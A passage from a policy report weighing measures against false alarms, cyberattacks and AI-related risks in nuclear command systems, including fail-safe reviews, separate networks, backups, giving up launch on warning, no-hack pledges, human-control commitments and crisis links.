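Ignoring a true warning can be disastrous. On the morning of 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft. An officer thought they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

For nuclear weapons, however, believing a false alarm is often a worse mistake than disbelieving a real attack. In the earlier example, a leader loses 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Striking because of a false alarm therefore causes an avoidable loss of 80, while disbelieving a real attack adds 20 to the loss. Disbelieving a real attack does more harm to a state that could barely retaliate afterward. If being struck first meant a loss of 160, the two mistakes would be equally bad.

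Disbelieving warnings of an attack could weaken deterrence if a rival expected the disbelief and thought a first strike could destroy most of the victim's weapons before the victim reacted. Suppose a state has 80 warheads in fixed silos and 20 on submarines at sea. If it dismisses a real warning, it may lose the 80, but the attacker still has to fear retaliation with the 20. A state with all 100 in silos would be in much greater danger. Even then, the rival would have to be confident that the victim would ignore the warning, which would be very hard to know in advance.

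The more likely harm is to signals short of war. Governments sometimes move nuclear forces where a rival can see them, as a warning not to go further. If the rival's analysts dismiss the images as fake or blame a faulty sensor, the warning fails. Cimbala describes how altered information could lead an aggressor to mistake its rival's show of resolve for backing down, continue its aggression and meet unexpected resistance. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* adds that disinformation could create political pressure on leaders to withhold a necessary response, even if they know the claims behind the pressure are false or incomplete.

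Schneider observes that uncertainty about cyber vulnerabilities can produce either complacency or anxiety. A government could go from one to the other within a day. Officers who had dismissed a series of outages as technical faults might learn that hackers had caused one of them, and then suspect an attack behind every later fault.

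## Measures against the three threats and what they cost

Governments can make their warning and command systems harder to break, give leaders more time to find out what an alarm means, or agree with rivals to leave certain targets alone. Each of these means giving up money, speed or military advantage, and a measure against one threat can make another worse.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, an independent group searches a country's nuclear weapons and command systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation, campaigns for such reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including coded locks, switches that prevent a detonation, and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. These protect mainly against glitches and unauthorised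 use, though reviewers can also look for ways hackers could get in. A government can hold a review without negotiating with anyone and benefits even if its rivals do nothing.

In the early 1990s, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a review committee under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Much of its 1992 report is still secret. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the United States finished adding them to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. The locks make an unauthorised launch harder, but a submarine crew that survives an attack cannot fire unless it receives the code.

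The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. A government could use one to stop a missile fired by mistake, but an enemy that stole the destruct code could stop a real retaliation. Little public information exists on whether the United States adopted any of these devices.

Congress ordered a second review in its defence law for 2022. *The Fail-Safe Review*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says the review aimed to find better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use caused by a false warning. The review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, and the public knows little about what it recommended. The secrecy makes sense because a list of weaknesses would help hackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the weaknesses were fixed. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France,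 the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, but it does not report a completed review in any of those countries.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for reviews that take account of AI. She warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they once could, that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central to decisions. She adds that the people who build the leading AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so a review would need both groups.

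Reviews would also have to be much more frequent. The two American reviews were about 30 years apart, but companies often replace their AI models within months, and a finding about one model may not apply to its successor.

### Separate networks

Separating nuclear from conventional networks mainly guards against classical cyberattacks that the victim might misread. An enemy that wanted to weaken regional missile defences would no longer have to hack the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack.

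The main cost would be a second set of satellites, cables and control centres. This would come on top of maintaining and modernising American NC3, which is officially estimated to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States also seems to be moving towards integrating its conventional and nuclear systems rather than separating them. In October 2024 the commander of its nuclear forces said that AI had the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

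Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make attacks on the nuclear ones rarer but more frightening. In the earlier example of a Russian hack on an American warning satellite, the hack would happen in about 31 per cent of such crises if the satellite also served conventional forces, and in about 3 per cent if it did not. A hack would raise the American estimate of the probability of a coming nuclear strike to 6 per cent if the satellite was shared and to 65 per cent if it was separate. Separation helps if officers would otherwise overreact to every intrusion into a shared system. But if an estimate of 6 per cent would lead only to a protest, separation may replace many harmless incidents with a few dangerous ones.

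Separation could also tempt an attacker, because a small network that serves only nuclear forces is a clear target. Trinkunas and Lin describe a worry that an attacker using only non-nuclear means might expect the victim to hesitate to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force. Hacking a separate network would suit such an attacker, since it could disable the victim's ability to retaliate without doing much other damage. Spreading the network over many nodes and paths would reduce the temptation, but it is also the most expensive design.

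### Simple backups and different suppliers

A simple backup protects against both cyberattacks and glitches if it does not share the main system's weaknesses. The US command system for missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft ran on 1970s computers and eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, according to HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day*. Equipment like this gives hackers few ways in, and engineers can check a small program more thoroughly than a large one. But spare parts and people who can repair it become scarce.

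Isolating a system makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. CSIS estimates that Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it still reached an isolated plant, possibly on an employee's USB drive. Hard-wired links are difficult to attack inside a country's own territory, but submarines on patrol and bombers in flight need radio or satellites. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) argues that the United States urgently needs an emergency backup in case it loses its satellite links.

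A basic backup helps more with retaliation than with judging a warning, because it can carry a short coded order but cannot show a president what dozens of sensors have detected. Every extra channel is also another way for a false order to get in, and crews need rules for handling conflicting orders. For example, someone must decide in advance which order counts if the main link carries an order to stand down and the backup carries an earlier order to fire.

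Buying from different suppliers limits the damage from a shared flaw. Suppose an adversary has a 1 per cent chance of sabotaging any given supplier of missile guidance chips. A state with one supplier has a 1 per cent chance of losing its whole missile force. If two suppliers each provide half the chips and the chances are independent, the state has about a 2 per cent chance of losing at least half its missiles, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of losing them all. Using two suppliers also means keeping two sets of spare parts and doing more work to make the equipment fit together.

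*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) recommends the same approach for military AI, along with limits on how much of a force any one node can reach. Torges thinks commanders have good reasons to accept such measures because the measures protect their own control. Checks on the commanders themselves, such as requiring a second person to agree, meet more resistance.

### Giving up launch on warning

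A state that gives up launch on warning is safer from false alarms, whether they come from a cyberattack, forged information or a system failure. Its leaders no longer have to act before warheads land, so they can wait for data from other sensors or see whether anything hits at the predicted time. Unlike most agreements, this helps even if the rival does not believe it, because it keeps the state from launching by mistake.

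In *"Hacking" Away at Risks Arising at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, Thies recommends moving from "launch under attack" to "decide under attack". Leaders could still choose a response while missiles were on the way, but they would not have to fire at once. Thies recommends the change because command systems are vulnerable to hackers and silos are vulnerable to missiles. Together, these vulnerabilities could put leaders under pressure to fire quickly on information they cannot trust.

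The main objection is that a state that waits could lose its land-based missiles. How serious that loss would be depends on what other weapons it has. In the earlier example, where being struck first meant a loss of 100, launching on a true warning reduces the loss by 20, and launching on a false one causes a loss of 80. Launch on warning is therefore worth having only if real attacks are more than four times as likely as false alarms convincing enough to cause a launch. For a state with nearly all its weapons in silos, being struck first might mean a loss of 160. Launching on a true warning would then reduce the loss by 80, so real attacks would need only to be more likely than convincing false alarms.

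Defenders of launch on warning can reply that this comparison ignores its deterrent effect. Suppose that giving it up would double the annual chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. For the state that loses 100 by being struck first, launch on warning would then be better if convincing false alarms occurred less than 1.5 times per 10,000 years on average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low would take about 20,000 years without a convincing false alarm. A doubling is also hard to believe for a state with submarines at sea, because an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from the submarines.

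Waiting is also a poor option if leaders cannot give orders after an attack, so a government that gave up launch on warning might first have to spend heavily on mobile command posts and communications that could survive one. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examines whether US leaders could still give orders, but it is classified and there is no redacted version.

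The United States and Russia still keep the option of launching before incoming warheads land. Daryl Kimball again urged the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The United Kingdom would give up very little by doing so, since all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

### A pledge not to hack nuclear command

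Nuclear-armed states could promise not to hack each other's NC3. CSIS argues that they should make this promise official policy even without verification, because it would set a norm and might reduce fears of an attack. Refraining from such hacking would also remove the risk that a victim copies the malicious code and uses it against the sender.

Verification is very difficult. Inspectors would have to search either the victim's most secret networks or the suspected hacker's intelligence agency, and neither country would allow it. Inspectors who found no intrusion could not prove that none existed. A victim that found malicious code might not be able to show who planted it, and might keep quiet to avoid revealing what it had learned.

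The scope of the pledge would be hard to settle too. If it banned only sabotage, a state caught with a program in a rival's network could claim it was for spying. If it banned spying as well, governments would lose information that can sometimes calm a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin point out that cyber espionage may improve a state's understanding of its opponent's intentions. The state that is better at hacking would also give up more than its rival. And a promise to leave shared networks alone would put useful conventional targets off limits in a war.

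A broken pledge not to intrude might be worse than no pledge. Governments now expect some spying, so finding an intruder is weak evidence of a planned attack. After a pledge, the same discovery would look much more sinister, even if the intruder worked for a third country or was a spy who had exceeded orders.

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have made such a pledge with a rival. Thies suggests that the United States and Russia take a smaller first step and describe to each other how they assess the risks of their own cyber operations. They could do this without giving up a capability or admitting an intrusion. The exchange might lead officials to ask, before approving an operation, what the other side would think if it found the code.

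### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar commitment in November 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as Resolution 80/23, quotes the Franco-British and Sino-American wording and adds a demand of its own:

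| Text | States behind it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 statement | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| November 2024 statement | China and the United States | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

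The difference matters because AI is more likely to inform a nuclear decision than to make one. The 2022 wording covers actions that inform the decision, so it would apply to a program that writes the warning summary a president reads. The same program would be compatible with the 2024 wording as long as the president decides.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, explains how the nuclear powers responded to the resolution, which is not legally binding. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored the benefits of AI. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked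 differences in how states manage and disclose their systems.

The objection about benefits has some substance. Agahi notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. But the resolution would not ban such software, since it demands only that humans keep control and oversight.

Progress since then has been slow. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that are committed to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, but that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*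 (2026), Scharre and Depp still see "modest progress" since 2024 and consider China's agreement a valuable first step.

These promises are meant to prevent a glitch in an automated system from starting a war without anyone deciding to. They cost little money, but a government gives up some speed and the option of an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, so some governments might prefer not to make such promises. Rivals also cannot easily verify them, because a state could change its software soon after an inspector left.

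Human control offers less protection if people defer to the machine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed it "almost started a war". People made the decisions, so a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped the operation.

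Keating sees this as a clear example of automation bias, but the public account does not explain how the analyst used AI. Schneider told him that intelligence officers have always passed on doubtful reports, and that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because someone found the error in time.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. They could, for example, plant errors in exercises and see whether officers catch them. If officers caught all of 60 planted errors, testers could be 95 per cent confident that officers would miss fewer than about 1 in 20 similar ones, at least in an exercise. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking actions that could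 lead to nuclear escalation. Even if a firebreak stopped a program from sending a launch order, a person could still act on a false report.

### Crisis links and the Year 2000 centre

A crisis link lets leaders or officers ask a rival about an alarm before they respond to it. It can help with all three threats, since the rival may know whether a missile launch was a test or whether a recording of its general is fake. Some rivals already have crisis links, such as the military hotline between India and Pakistan. The American review of 1992 recommended links among more than two countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is working on one called CATALINK. The institute's website, which carries Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), describes the project as a resilient global communications system meant to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

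A communication link between rivals costs little compared with new satellites, but its value depends on what the two sides can show each other. In the earlier example, a dead warning link during a severe crisis raised the estimated chance of an attack to 83 per cent. If the rival then telephones to deny attacking, the estimate should fall only to 82 per cent, assuming that an innocent rival would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 95 per cent of the time. If the rival instead shares evidence that it would be ten times as likely to provide if innocent, such as live data from its missile bases, the estimate should fall to about 32 per cent. But a government may be reluctant to ask for such evidence, because asking reveals that its warning system has failed.

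On 30 December 1999, the United States and Russia opened the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat the year 2000 as 1900, and people worried that this would cause false alarms in either country's missile warning system. American and Russian officers worked together at the centre so that each side could assure the other that it was not launching a first strike.

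On 31 December, American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia had fired in the war in Chechnya. No nuclear crisis had occurred by the time the centre closed on 15 January 2000. The centre may not have prevented one, since the computers might have worked properly anyway, but it showed that two nuclear rivals could share warning information while both kept nuclear missiles ready to launch at short notice.

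The conditions were unusually favourable. Both governments knew the date of the possible failure, neither had caused it, and both would have suffered from a false alarm. By contrast, a cyberattack or a forged video comes without warning, and the other country may be responsible for it. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did.

A temporary centre could still be useful for other expected events, such as the replacement of a major warning system or another date problem. On 19 January 2038, many older programs that count the seconds since 1970 will exceed the largest number they can store.

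### Which measures need others to work

Some measures work well only after a government has adopted others. A promise not to hack NC3 is easier to keep if the other side's nuclear and conventional networks are separate, because a state can then tell which ones to avoid. But a state that separates its networks would have to tell its rivals which ones are nuclear, which would give them a list of targets. Separating networks without providing good backups could therefore leave a state worse off if a rival broke the promise.

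Secure backups give a government that fears hackers less reason to remove its electronic locks or delegate launch authority. They also make it safer to give up launch on warning, because leaders who expect to remain in contact with their forces have less reason to hurry.

These measures are harder for some countries than for others. The United States can pay for backups and rely on its submarines while it checks a warning. A country with a small land-based force and few sensors would gain most from extra time, but it would also take the greatest risk by waiting. It may first have to make its weapons harder to destroy.
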